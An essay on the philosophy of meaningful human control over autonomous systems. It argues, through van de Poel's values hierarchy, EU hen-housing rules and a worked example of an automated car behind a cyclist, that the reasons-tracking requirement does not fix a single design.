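# Why the requirement that autonomous systems respond to human reasons does not fix their design

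## What does it mean for a machine to respond to human reasons?

Meaningful human control is the kind of human control over an autonomous system that keeps people morally responsible for what it does, even when nobody operates it directly. The term comes from the debate on weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and researchers have since applied it to self-driving vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and smart homes (Kozlovski 2025, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*). One influential account holds that a system is under such control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Engineers need to turn this requirement into a property they can build and test, but it can lead them to several such properties that no single machine could have together. This is partly because of how philosophers formulated the requirement.

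### Origins in the debate on weapons

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned systems. It described an aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who then authorises any attack. The ministry added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be a small technical step, and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, objected in *Killer Robots* (2013). It pointed out that a human always sets certain parameters of a weapon's mission, but denied that this alone is sufficient control. It called for "meaningful human control" over each attack, which requires that the people planning the attack have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that an operator start the attack by a positive action,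 and that these people answer for the outcome.

"Meaningful human control" emerged as a major theme at the first United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, which delegations from 87 countries attended in May 2014, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*. As the phrase spread, it lost precision. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so that one speaker might mean control over whole weapon systems and another control over their critical functions. The adjective "meaningful", however, was deliberately vague. Article 36 (2016) started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control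 at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer tells them to, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control. "Meaningful" referred to some level of control above that person's, and the organisation left states to negotiate the exact level.

Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They explain in more detail why it is not enough to have a person "in the loop", meaning somewhere in the process. That person may influence one part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally. They may also lack information or options, be unable to respond appropriately under pressure, or misjudge what the machine can do. Criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so if a government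 simply names a responsible officer, holding that officer responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Writers on the subject call the result a responsibility gap, in which the machine does harm and no human meets the conditions for being held responsible.

Physical closeness to a decision also does not determine whether a human has meaningful control over it. Some critics of autonomous weapons insisted on a human decision shortly before each attack, while the legal scholar Roorda thought that NATO's targeting procedures could secure control with nobody involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. They argue that policy-makers and designers lack a theory of meaningful human control, and so do not know which regulations and design guidelines to derive from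 it.

### Guidance control

They found their theory in the philosophy of moral responsibility, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had published an account of "guidance control" in 1998. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, explains the idea with a car. A driver wants to turn right, steers right, and the car goes right. Unknown to him, the steering is faulty, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to go left. He could not have made the car go anywhere else, but he still guided it, which he would not have done if a sneeze had jerked the wheel. Fischer thinks that responsibility requires this kind of guidance but does not require the power to bring about a different outcome. On his account, responsibility depends on the process that actually produced the act. He calls this process the "mechanism", by which he means little more than the way the act came about.

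As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) state the account in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and to act differently when the reasons differ, and "moderately" sets a separate standard for each.

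Fischer and Ravizza set a much stricter standard for receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, than for reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. If the same mechanism would lead the buyer to see a sufficient reason not to buy at $5 million, it has some receptivity. But if the buyer would see no such reason at $6 million, the buyer's responses would make no sense. They therefore require *regular* receptivity, meaning that the cases where the agent would recognise sufficient reasons form an understandable pattern, and that some of those reasons are moral. Reactivity requires only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. An agoraphobic who sees every reason to go outside and help someone in the street, but cannot make himself go, shows that an agent can recognise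 a reason without being able to act on it.

Ownership is a separate requirement from responsiveness to reasons. Someone who secretly stimulated another person's brain could in principle leave that person responsive to reasons, but the resulting acts would hardly be that person's own. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. They see, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally because of those effects. A person who settles an important question by tossing a coin, knowing that the result is random, owns that way of deciding and cannot blame the coin.

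The account has a weakness that matters more for machines than it may seem to. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but cannot recognise yours as a reason not to slap you. His mechanism still passes Fischer and Ravizza's tests for regular receptivity, which does not require perfection, and for reactivity. He therefore has guidance control when he slaps you, even though he could not have recognised the reason not to. A vehicle could have the same kind of defect and brake for everyone except people in wheelchairs. Todd and Tognazzini think a repair can save the theory, and one they consider is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present.

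### From guidance control to tracking and tracing

To apply this theory to machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first widen what counts as the mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza had in mind a process within one person's head, but some philosophers of mind hold that human thinking extends into tools and surroundings. If they are right, an autonomous weapon or car can be part of the mechanism through which people act, and the question becomes whether the people and the machine together respond to reasons. The theory suits this use because it does not base responsibility on a uniquely human power to escape causation, so handing part of a decision to a machine does not automatically end anyone's responsibility.

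Next they restate reasons-responsiveness as "tracking", an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief is knowledge only if it would have changed with the facts. Suppose a viewer sees Federer win Wimbledon and switches off the television, not realizing that the broadcaster was replaying last year's final during a rain break. The viewer's belief that Federer has won this year may turn out to be true. But the viewer would have believed the same if Federer had gone on to lose, so the viewer did not know it. Similarly, if a soldier relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target, the system tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were absent.

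A system under meaningful human control has to do this for both the facts and people's reasons. The tracking condition requires it to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This condition is counterfactual. A system that takes the course of action favoured by the relevant reasons may do so by luck. It tracks those reasons only if it would have behaved differently had they been different. The words "in the circumstances" also seem to deal with the wheelchair case, since they make the test depend on the reasons actually present rather than on a generally respectable pattern.

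The standard illustration of tracking is the mercury column in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature of the room. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that the mercury should stay where it is if the humidity changes and the temperature does not. A system that tracks one thing must not follow something else in its place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. It was in fact detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results on the tested cases are therefore weak evidence of tracking. Neither the mercury nor the classifier understands anything, and the theory does not require them to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly in a footnote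 that the system needs no general capacity for moral understanding.

For autonomous systems, the ownership condition becomes the tracing condition. A drunk driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the earlier decision to drink before driving. With autonomous systems, responsibility can also trace to other people. A pilot ought to check in advance whether the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will allow the right action in an emergency, but has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics to do so. If they failed to do their part, responsibility may trace to them. The condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold that person accountable for what it does.

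The same person must both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap, even though different people in the organisation meet each condition.

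### What counts as a system, and what counts as a reason

In this theory, a "system" includes more than the machine. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, treat a driving system as including the people and vehicles, the whole traffic environment, and the surrounding social, legal and political infrastructure. Designers can therefore improve tracking without changing the software. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, for example, planners can give automated vehicles their own lane. Tracking also depends on what people know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent too much. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

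"Reason" is just as broad, covering a driver's intention to brake, a plan to get home, traffic law and the values of a society. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio order these reasons from proximal, or close to a particular action, to distal. Road signs count too, because they express the intentions of the people who designed the roads. Kozlovski calls "moral reason" a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values, and argues that this looseness keeps the theory usable in many fields. Veluwenkamp's *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) is stricter, requiring normative reasons, which really count in favour of an act, rather than the motivating reasons for which a person in fact acts.

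Kozlovski also says that, to track reasons, a self-driving car has to identify the relevant ones, weigh them against each other and settle on an action. This is much more than the thermometer example suggests, since the mercury follows a single quantity and there is nothing to weigh.

Four words in the tracking condition remain open:

- "Relevant" does not tell a designer which reasons matter in which situation. For a car, these might be the written traffic rules alone, or some unwritten conventions of the road as well.
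- "Moral" does not separate moral reasons from mere preferences, or good reasons from bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can track the reasons of a commander who knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack.
- "Human" excludes machines as the source of the reasons, but leaves a choice among operators, designers, programmers, legislators and others.
- "Responsive" sets no level. A care robot should presumably react more readily to signs of distress than a service robot in a shop, and for any system somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough.

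None of this escaped the two philosophers, who write that designers have to establish whose reasons count, and which, case by case.

An answer would eventually have to be stated as design requirements, the most specific level of the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's "values hierarchy". At the top are values, which are things people think worth protecting or promoting, such as safety. Below them are design norms, which prescribe what a system must do or be like in a given context, for example that a car must give way to pedestrians at crossings. Design requirements are properties concrete enough to build and test, such as a maximum stopping distance at a given speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to reach this last level, since they hold that ethical aims should eventually become requirements for engineering and software. Yet their design guideline for tracking restates the tracking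 condition, that the system should track the relevant human moral reasons on a sufficient number of occasions.

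## Why can a design requirement not be deduced from a value?

Van de Poel set out the values hierarchy in *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), a chapter in Michelfelder, McCarthy and Goldberg's collection *Philosophy and Engineering*. His main example is the housing of laying hens, which is a useful comparison because it involves no autonomous systems and no theory of responsibility. If the step from value to requirement leaves room for choice even there, then the openness of the tracking condition is not due only to how two philosophers worded it.

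### From animal welfare to square centimetres

Farmers adopted battery cages mainly because they made egg production efficient. Efficiency was easy to turn into measurable requirements, such as eggs per hen, feed weight relative to egg weight, and mortality. Animal welfare was harder, because the engineers who designed the cages did not know what it involved for a hen. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in their natural surroundings, used natural behaviour as a reference point. If caged hens never did something that hens normally do, this might show that they had failed to adapt. On this basis ethologists attributed "ethological needs" to hens, and over time four design norms emerged. Hens should have enough living space, nests to lay in, litter in which to scratch and take dust baths, and perches to rest on.

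European legislators turned these norms into numerical requirements, first for battery cages coming into use after 1 January 1988 and again in a 1999 directive. That directive banned new conventional cages from 2003 and phased out the rest by 2012. It also set requirements for enriched cages, which have areas for nests, litter and perches, and for systems such as aviaries, where hens can use several levels.

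| Design norm | Battery cages, 1988 rules | Enriched cages, 1999 directive | Aviaries, 1999 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living space | 450 cm² of floor per hen | 750 cm² per hen, 600 cm² of it usable | About 1,100 cm² of usable area per hen |
| Nests | No requirement | A nest | One for every seven hens, or 1 m² of group nest for at most 120 hens |
| Litter | No requirement | Enough for pecking and scratching | 250 cm² per hen, covering at least a third of the ground |
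| Perches | No requirement | 15 cm per hen | 15 cm per hen, without sharp edges |

All three sets of requirements start from the same value, but animal welfare alone does not explain why a hen in an enriched cage gets 750 cm² and a hen in an aviary about 1,100, or why the 1988 rules left out nests, litter and perches. Conventional cages cannot provide these, so requiring them would have effectively banned the most common system. Van de Poel reports that regulators thought this economically undesirable. So concern for economic efficiency limited how far the law protected animal welfare.

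Translating a value into design requirements can also take a long time, even when engineers know the value well. Aircraft designers needed about 25 years to turn the vague idea of good "flying qualities" into more or less well-defined requirements.

### How the levels are connected

Designers work down the hierarchy, specifying a value as design norms and those norms as design requirements. They pursue each element *for the sake of* the one above it.

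This upward relation runs only one way. Hens should have living space for the sake of their welfare, but it makes no sense to say that their welfare is a value for the sake of living space. "For the sake of" also covers several different relations. The lower element may be a means to the higher one, a smaller goal that contributes to it, something that enables it without contributing directly, or something that removes an obstacle to it.

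Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, apply the hierarchy to privacy. The people affected by a system may, in a given context, take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to have their data erased. Informed consent then becomes a requirement that users actively opt in, and confidentiality becomes a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Designers can ask for the reasoning behind each link, such as why a right to erasure is a means to privacy.

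A good answer gives a reason for the lower element but does not rule out alternatives. People who care about privacy have reason to want opt-in consent, but they also have reason to want a system that never collects the data. According to Van de Poel, a well-justified value does not automatically justify a requirement that specifies it, and how far it does so depends on how plausible the specification is.

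Designers get from a value to a design requirement in two steps. The first, from a value to a norm, goes from what is good to what somebody should do, and philosophers disagree about how these are connected. Consequentialists think that we have reason to bring about what is valuable. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that to call something valuable is to say that it is rational to take a certain favourable attitude towards it. Van de Poel avoids the dispute by relying on a weaker principle that both sides could accept, that if something is valuable, people have reason to respond to it positively in some way. They might increase, protect, respect, admire or enjoy it. So even a designer who is certain that beauty or democracy is a value does not yet know what to do about it.

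Designers who turn a norm into a requirement add information about its scope, goal or means. Van de Poel gives the example of a norm to maximise the operational safety of a chemical plant. Designers can turn this into a requirement to add redundant safety valves (the means) to minimise the probability of fatal accidents (the goal) when operators run the plant appropriately (the scope). A valid deduction only draws out what its premises already contain. The norm does not mention valves, so designers cannot deduce the requirement to add them from it.

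Part of what is missing is factual. If the main danger of an installation is that it explodes, engineers will specify safety as a low probability of explosion. If it is more likely to leak something toxic, they may try to limit the leaks or replace the substance with a harmless one. But van de Poel says that there is usually some "latitude" or "discretion" as well, and that using it takes value judgement. An engineer who knows everything about the leaking installation may still have to choose between fewer leaks and a harmless substitute that costs more.

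### When is a specification adequate?

Even so, some specifications are better than others. Van de Poel first asks whether a norm is an appropriate response to the value it is meant to serve. Enjoying a beautiful sunset is appropriate and trying to improve it would be odd, but an architect should try to make a building beautiful. He also asks whether the norms are sufficient when taken together, since a designer could otherwise pick one convenient response and ignore the rest. The 1988 cage rules fail this second test because 450 cm² of floor without a nest, litter or a perch is hardly a sufficient response to the value of animal welfare.

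Any design that meets a requirement should also count as meeting the norm that the requirement specifies. Minimising fatal accidents seems to fail this test as a specification of safety, since some accidents injure people without killing them. But suppose statistics show that, in one type of plant, fatal and non-fatal accidents always rise and fall together. Minimising fatal accidents would then minimise non-fatal ones too, and the specification would pass. Whether a requirement is adequate can therefore depend on the plant.

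This test also shows why inferences in the hierarchy run upwards, from requirement to norm. Let *G* be the set of designs that meet the general norm in a given context, and *S* the set that meet the specific requirement. The specification is adequate if every design in *S* is also in *G* (*S* ⊆ *G*). To deduce the requirement from the norm, one would need the reverse, that every design in *G* is also in *S* (*G* ⊆ *S*). This fails whenever *S* is smaller than *G*, because some designs then meet the norm without meeting the requirement. If 1,100 cm² per hen is enough living space in an aviary, for example, it does not follow that 1,050 cm² is too little. *G* will also usually have other subsets that could have served as the specification.

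Van de Poel reaches the same conclusion without using set theory. His criteria exclude some translations, but they usually leave more than one that is reasonably defensible, and he offers no method for choosing among these. Drawing a hierarchy is still useful because it makes the choices visible, so people can find out exactly where they disagree. He considers this transparency a minimum in a democratic society, since designs affect many people besides the designers.

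### Defining a value and specifying it

Designers who want to specify a value need some idea of what the value is. Van de Poel calls the work of defining or analysing it conceptualisation. Conceptualisation clarifies what the value already contains, whereas specification adds content that depends on the context. Freedom, for example, might be the absence of external constraints or the ability to make one's own choices. Van de Poel prefers the second definition, because friends, families and promises constrain people, yet most people take them on willingly and don't feel less free. A good conception fits people's reasons for caring about the value, though several conceptions may do so.

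Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, shows how much can depend on this, using an e-health app and three conceptions of privacy:

- If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as it can, store them anonymously where possible and delete them after some time.
- If privacy is control over one's own information, the app needs an interface where users decide who may see what and can later change their minds, and a database that keeps track of these decisions.
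- If privacy is "contextual integrity", information should go only where the norms of the context allow, for example to a user's doctor but not to their employer. The designers have to establish these norms beforehand and build them into the app.

Other values also call for different designs depending on how they are understood. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, point out that a social media platform for deliberative democracy needs completely different mechanisms from one for direct democracy.

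The three-level hierarchy leaves this work out. After van de Poel lectured on the subject in 2018, a report by the Delft Design for Values Institute, *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), proposed adding conceptualisation as a fourth level. The report raised the question of whether a different conception of animal welfare would have led to different norms for hens. It might have, since one could, as van de Poel had noted in 2013, define welfare by how animals feel, measured for instance by stress. He had also given a reason to doubt the ethologists' standard: few people would accept that killing is part of human welfare because humans in "natural" circumstances felt a need for it.

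Since a value usually has several specifications, designers can sometimes resolve a conflict between two values by trying other adequate specifications until they find requirements that do not conflict. Van de Poel calls this respecification. Suppose the makers of the e-health app want to protect privacy and also give doctors a full medical history. These aims conflict if the makers specify privacy as collecting as little data as possible, but one app can achieve both if they specify it as keeping the history from everyone except the treating doctor.

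This argument depends on what counts as "adequate". The 1988 cage rules also removed a conflict between animal welfare and cheap eggs, by setting the welfare standard so low that battery cages met it. Designers who may choose among specifications can choose the one that costs them least, unless the tests of adequacy exclude it.

### Richardson's account and its critics

Van de Poel's account of specification draws on the philosopher Henry Richardson, who introduced the idea in "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990). Richardson wanted a better way to handle conflicts between moral principles. Some philosophers tried to deduce answers from principles, but principles are usually too abstract for that. Others balanced the principles against each other case by case, which Richardson considered arbitrary. He proposed making the principles more specific, so that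 they would often stop conflicting.

To count as a specification, a change to a principle must meet Richardson's conditions, which Furlan (2024) lists in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. If both norms are read as holding without exception, whatever satisfies the specified norm must also satisfy the original. The specified norm must also add relevant, substantive clauses about what people should do, or where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. Adding an exception is not enough. For example, respect for patients' autonomy can become respect for their autonomy *by following their advance directives* once they are no longer competent to decide. An advance directive is a document in which people state beforehand which treatment they would want.

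The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who adopted the method, offered a similar rule: "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant." Richardson objected to it, and *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* (2006) explains the difficulty. A patient may have changed their mind without changing the document. A doctor who then follows the document obeys the rule but does not respect the patient's autonomy. Because the rule no longer mentions autonomy, following it does not ensure that the doctor satisfies the original principle.

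Richardson's conditions exclude bad specifications like this one, but many other specifications meet them. He relies on coherence to choose among these: a specification is defensible if it makes the norms that people accept on reflection support one another better. His critics find this too weak. Beauchamp and Childress warned that specification "may be arbitrary, lack impartiality, or fail for other reasons". Furlan objects that there are many ways to specify a principle, and that supporters of the method have not fully worked out how to compare them. Beauchamp supports his principles by their fit with considered moral judgements, but Furlan argues that Kantians and utilitarians could also meet Beauchamp's conditions for such judgements, with quite different principles.

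One of Richardson's own cases shows how serious the problem is. The parents of a severely malformed newborn ask doctors to withhold food and water. The norm against killing conflicts with respect for the parents' reasonable choices and with the duty to benefit the patient. Richardson suggests a narrower norm against killing. It generally protects innocent humans who have attained self-consciousness, and humans who have the potential to develop it and would not be better off dead, but no one else. As *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* points out, he gives almost no argument for making self-consciousness so important. He also suggests narrowing the norm about parents, so that doctors respect only those choices that don't violate the child's rights. Someone who thinks every newborn has a right to food could accept this second change, refuse the parents' request and have norms that cohere just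 as well.

Richardson's defence of his method only partly answers the charge. He says that intuitive balancing is itself arbitrary and lacks rational grounding. He also expects good norms to come from many practitioners and theorists building on one another's work. This is a good reason to prefer a norm that others can examine over an unexplained intuition, but it does not show that the collaboration would produce a single norm. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* adds that a specified norm states the conclusion of an argument but does not include the argument. People who apply the norm later may never learn which considerations counted against it.

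Furlan also sees a contradiction in the method, since a specification must both respect the content of the original norm and change it. Richardson allows the new norm either to stand alongside the old one or to replace it. If both stay in force, the set of norms changes but the old norm keeps its content. If the new norm replaces the old one, Furlan's worry is justified. Once "450 cm² per hen" has replaced "enough living space", a farmer who provides 450 cm² complies fully, even if the hens cannot turn around.

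### Does a missing premise restore the deduction?

A logician could object that any argument becomes deductive once somebody writes in the premise it lacks. For the aviary, the result would look like this:

1. An aviary must give hens enough living space.
2. An aviary gives hens enough living space only if it provides at least 1,100 cm² per hen.
3. Therefore, an aviary must provide at least 1,100 cm² per hen.

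This argument is valid, and the method works for any value and any requirement, because one can always add a premise that links the two. The objection is therefore correct that a valid argument can be constructed for any requirement, so Van de Poel's claim has to be the narrower one that a requirement does not follow from the value alone.

But a farmer who prefers 900 cm² can write a premise with that number and get an equally valid argument. Both arguments start from the norm of enough living space, so this norm is no basis for choosing between them. Anyone who defends the figure of 1,100 must defend the premise that contains it. Someone still has to choose a figure, but now does so in choosing a premise rather than in moving from norm to requirement. Likewise, an engineer can deduce a maximum stopping distance from the tracking condition only by adding premises, such as one about whose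 reasons the car should respond to.

The "only if" in the added premise also means that 1,100 cm² is required, not just adequate. If it were just adequate, designers could use another adequate specification instead. To make it a requirement, somebody has to decide that designers should use this one, and no fact about hens could make that decision correct. It may still be sensible, since inspectors need a number to check even if science does not single one out.

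Facts can help to justify the added premise, as the accident statistics did for the chemical plant. Definitions help less, because conceptualising a value adds no content to it and can usually be done in several ways. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specifying a moral principle always involves an appeal to human goods and evils, and so requires a theory of the good, which Beauchamp and Childress lack. If this is right, the added premise is partly an ethical claim, and people with different theories of the good may add different ones.

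Furlan would go further and doubt that anyone can write the premise in full. He defends the view that morality is "uncodifiable". A feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for less, or even against it, when other facts change, and there may be infinitely many such facts. A premise that links a moral norm to measurements would then hold only with an open-ended list of exceptions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart likewise thought that rules always need some interpretation, however strict their wording. The requirements for aviaries fit Hart's view, since they specify 15 cm of perch per hen but also require the perches to be "adequate".

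Uncodifiability is disputed, however. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks it shows only the limits of what humans can formulate. A designer also does not need a premise that covers every case. A premise that holds for a known type of aviary and a known breed of hen may be safe enough to use, provided people are willing to revise it when circumstances change.

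## How can one requirement lead to designs that contradict each other?

One requirement can lead to contradictory designs when it has two adequate specifications and no single design can satisfy both. Different specifications don't always conflict. If one regulator takes "enough living space" to mean at least 900 cm² per hen and another takes it to mean at least 1,100, an aviary with 1,100 cm² per hen satisfies both. The Delft Design for Values Institute quotes an example of a conflict from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, in which engineers have to build privacy protection into a hospital's patient records. They might let only authorised staff open particular parts of a record. Someone who understands privacy as control over information about oneself might prefer a system that, by default, gives access only to the patient. Both systems protect privacy in some sense, but the hospital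 cannot set both defaults for the same record.

This is specification underdetermination. A requirement *R* underdetermines design in a context *C* if at least two sets of norms are each adequate for *R* in *C* and no design can meet both. Let *G* again be the set of designs that meet the general requirement in that context, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the designs that meet each set of norms. Three things must then hold:

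- *S*₁ ⊆ *G* and *S*₂ ⊆ *G*, so both sets of norms are adequate.
- *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ = ∅, so no design meets both.
- Neither *S*₁ nor *S*₂ is empty, so somebody could build a design of each kind. Without this condition, an impossible norm would count as adequate for any requirement, because no design could meet the norm and fail the requirement.

The definition also covers trivial cases. If a car has to be easy to see, its makers can paint it entirely yellow or entirely orange, but not both, and hardly anyone has reason to care which. The choice matters more when different people lose out under each specification.

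### A car behind a cyclist

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) put such a case to 18 experts on automated vehicles. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting. If it keeps its speed, the trip will take 20 minutes and the passenger will be on time. The car then comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing in either direction and no safe passing zone is in sight, but the oncoming lane is empty.

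The passenger wants to get past the cyclist, the cyclist wants the car to keep a safe distance, and the road policymaker, who is responsible for the lines, wants everyone to stay in their own lane for safety. Suryana and colleagues also describe three things the car could do, each of which disregards one of these people. Staying behind the cyclist disregards the passenger's wish to be on time, squeezing past within the lane disregards the cyclist's safety, and using the opposite lane disregards the policymaker's rule.

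The scenario gives no speeds or sight distance, so the figures used here are illustrative. The car travels at 36 km/h (10 m/s) and the cyclist at 18 km/h (5 m/s). Each lane is 3.5 m wide, and the car can see 200 m of empty road. A "safe passing zone" here means a stretch where the markings allow overtaking. If it meant any stretch where overtaking would be safe, nobody could defend crossing the lines.

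Following the cyclist for *t* minutes delays the passenger by *t*/2 minutes, because the car goes half as fast as it otherwise would. If the car meets the cyclist halfway through the trip and never passes, the remaining ten minutes become twenty, and the passenger arrives ten minutes late.

The car cannot stay in its lane and still leave the cyclist 1.5 m. Suppose the cyclist takes up the outer metre of the lane and the car is 1.8 m wide. Staying in the lane then leaves a gap of 0.7 m. To leave 1.5 m, the car needs 1 + 1.5 + 1.8 = 4.3 m of road, which puts it 0.8 m over the line. A car that passes with a 0.7 m gap in order to obey the markings hardly responds to the cyclist's reasons, and norms that allowed this would fail the adequacy test.

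### Three sets of norms

Three designers could work down from the tracking condition to design requirements as follows, each starting with a different choice of people and reasons.

| | *Follow* | *Overtake* | *Ask* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and reasons | The policymaker's decision to forbid crossing; the cyclist's wish for a safe distance | The cyclist's wish for a safe distance; the safety of oncoming traffic; travellers' general interest in avoiding delay | The passenger's plans for this trip; the safety of the cyclist and oncoming traffic |
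| Design norm | The car must obey the markings and must not crowd the cyclist | The car must pass slow cyclists whenever it can do so safely | The car must leave the decision to cross a solid line to the passenger |
| Design requirements | Never cross a solid line, and stay at least 12 m behind the cyclist; at a broken line, pass on the same conditions as *Overtake* | Pass if the oncoming lane is clear for 150 m and the car can leave a side gap of 1.5 m; otherwise stay 12 m behind | When both conditions for *Overtake* hold, display a question; cross if, and only if, the passenger agrees and the conditions still hold |

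The figure of 150 m is based on the car pulling out 12 m behind the cyclist and returning to its lane 12 m ahead. If the car is 4 m long and the bicycle 2 m, the car has to gain 12 + 12 + 4 + 2 = 30 m on the cyclist. It gains 5 m every second, so this takes 6 seconds, in which the car travels 60 m. An oncoming vehicle at the same speed would travel another 60 m. A safety margin of 30 m brings the total to 150 m.

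In general, the car needs a clear distance of *L*(*v* + *u*)/(*v* − *c*) + *m*, where *L* is the distance it has to gain, *v* its speed, *u* the speed of an oncoming vehicle, *c* the cyclist's speed and *m* the margin. The result depends heavily on *u*, which the designer has to guess because the car cannot yet see the oncoming vehicle. If oncoming traffic might be doing 72 km/h, the car needs 210 m. It can see only 200 m, so *Overtake* would keep it behind the cyclist.

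With *Ask*, the passenger also needs time to answer. If that takes four seconds, the car moves forward 20 m behind the cyclist, and an oncoming vehicle moves 40 m towards it. A vehicle that was just out of sight at 200 m could be only 140 m away when the passenger says yes. The car therefore has to check again before it crosses, and may have to stay behind the cyclist even with the passenger's permission.

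Suppose the car reaches the cyclist with 200 m of empty road ahead. Under *Follow* it stays behind, under *Overtake* it pulls out, and under *Ask* it stays behind and displays the question. If the passenger then agrees and the lane is still clear, *Ask* requires the car to cross the lines, which *Follow* forbids. If the passenger refuses, *Ask* requires the car to stay behind, while *Overtake* requires it to pass. So no car can meet more than one of these sets of norms.

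### Does each set meet the tracking condition?

Tracking is counterfactual, so one can check whether each set is adequate by changing the reasons and seeing whether the car's behaviour changes with them.

A *Follow* car would have passed the cyclist if the policymaker had thought crossing safe here and put down a broken line. Its requirements need the clause about broken lines to ensure this. Without it, a car that never overtakes would also meet the requirements, but it would obey the policymaker only by luck. A *Follow* car behaves the same whether or not the passenger has a meeting, but this need not disqualify it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as legislators or policymakers.

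An *Overtake* car would have stayed behind if another vehicle had been approaching or the cyclist had needed more room. It ignores the lines but responds to the danger they are there to prevent, which is why the policymaker in the scenario wants people to keep to their lanes. It does not respond to the meeting, since it would also pull out on a leisurely Sunday drive. Designers who think this passenger's plans are relevant have reason to prefer *Ask*, which lets the passenger decide that being five minutes late does not matter.

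Each set therefore meets the tracking condition under some view of which reasons are relevant, though not all under the *same* view. If the policymaker's rule is binding, *Overtake* and *Ask* fail, and if the passenger's lateness is a relevant reason, *Follow* fails. The tracking condition does not contain any of these views. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the norms and values the system should follow. So the condition, as worded, allows all three sets. This does not make them equally good, and someone may have an excellent argument for *Follow*, but that argument will need a premise about relevance or priority that the condition does not supply.

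Designers who agree on which value matters most can still produce contradictory designs. Van de Poel distinguishes disputes about whether a value is relevant to a design, how important it is, how best to understand it, and how to specify it for the task. Supporters of *Follow* and *Overtake* could agree that safety comes first, but the former could specify it as obeying the markings and the latter as keeping a clear distance and a side gap. Some of the interviewed experts cited safety as a reason to follow, and others cited it as a reason to overtake.

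### How this differs from similar problems

Specification underdetermination differs from vagueness, though the two are easily confused. A term is vague if it has borderline cases. "A safe side gap" is vague because nobody can say exactly how wide a gap must be to be safe. Designers can fix this by choosing a number. One may choose 1.5 m and another 2 m, but a car that leaves 2 m satisfies both. Setting a precise boundary helps less with "relevant reasons", because the designers of *Follow* and *Ask* give the final say to different people rather than drawing the same boundary in slightly different places.

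The contradiction also differs from engineers' ordinary freedom to choose means, such as cameras or radar for detecting cyclists, because engineers can fit both to the same car.

Kozlovski's "reasons underdetermination" is also a different problem. In his cases, even after someone has settled which reasons count, those reasons show neither that one of two options is better nor that they are equally good. Here, each set of norms determines exactly what the car should do, but the sets conflict with each other.

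The designs of the three cars can conflict even when their designers agree on every speed and distance in the scene, so a lack of facts need not explain the conflict either. Better sensors might help a car that cannot tell whether the oncoming lane is empty, but they would not resolve this disagreement.

### Would a sharper description leave only one?

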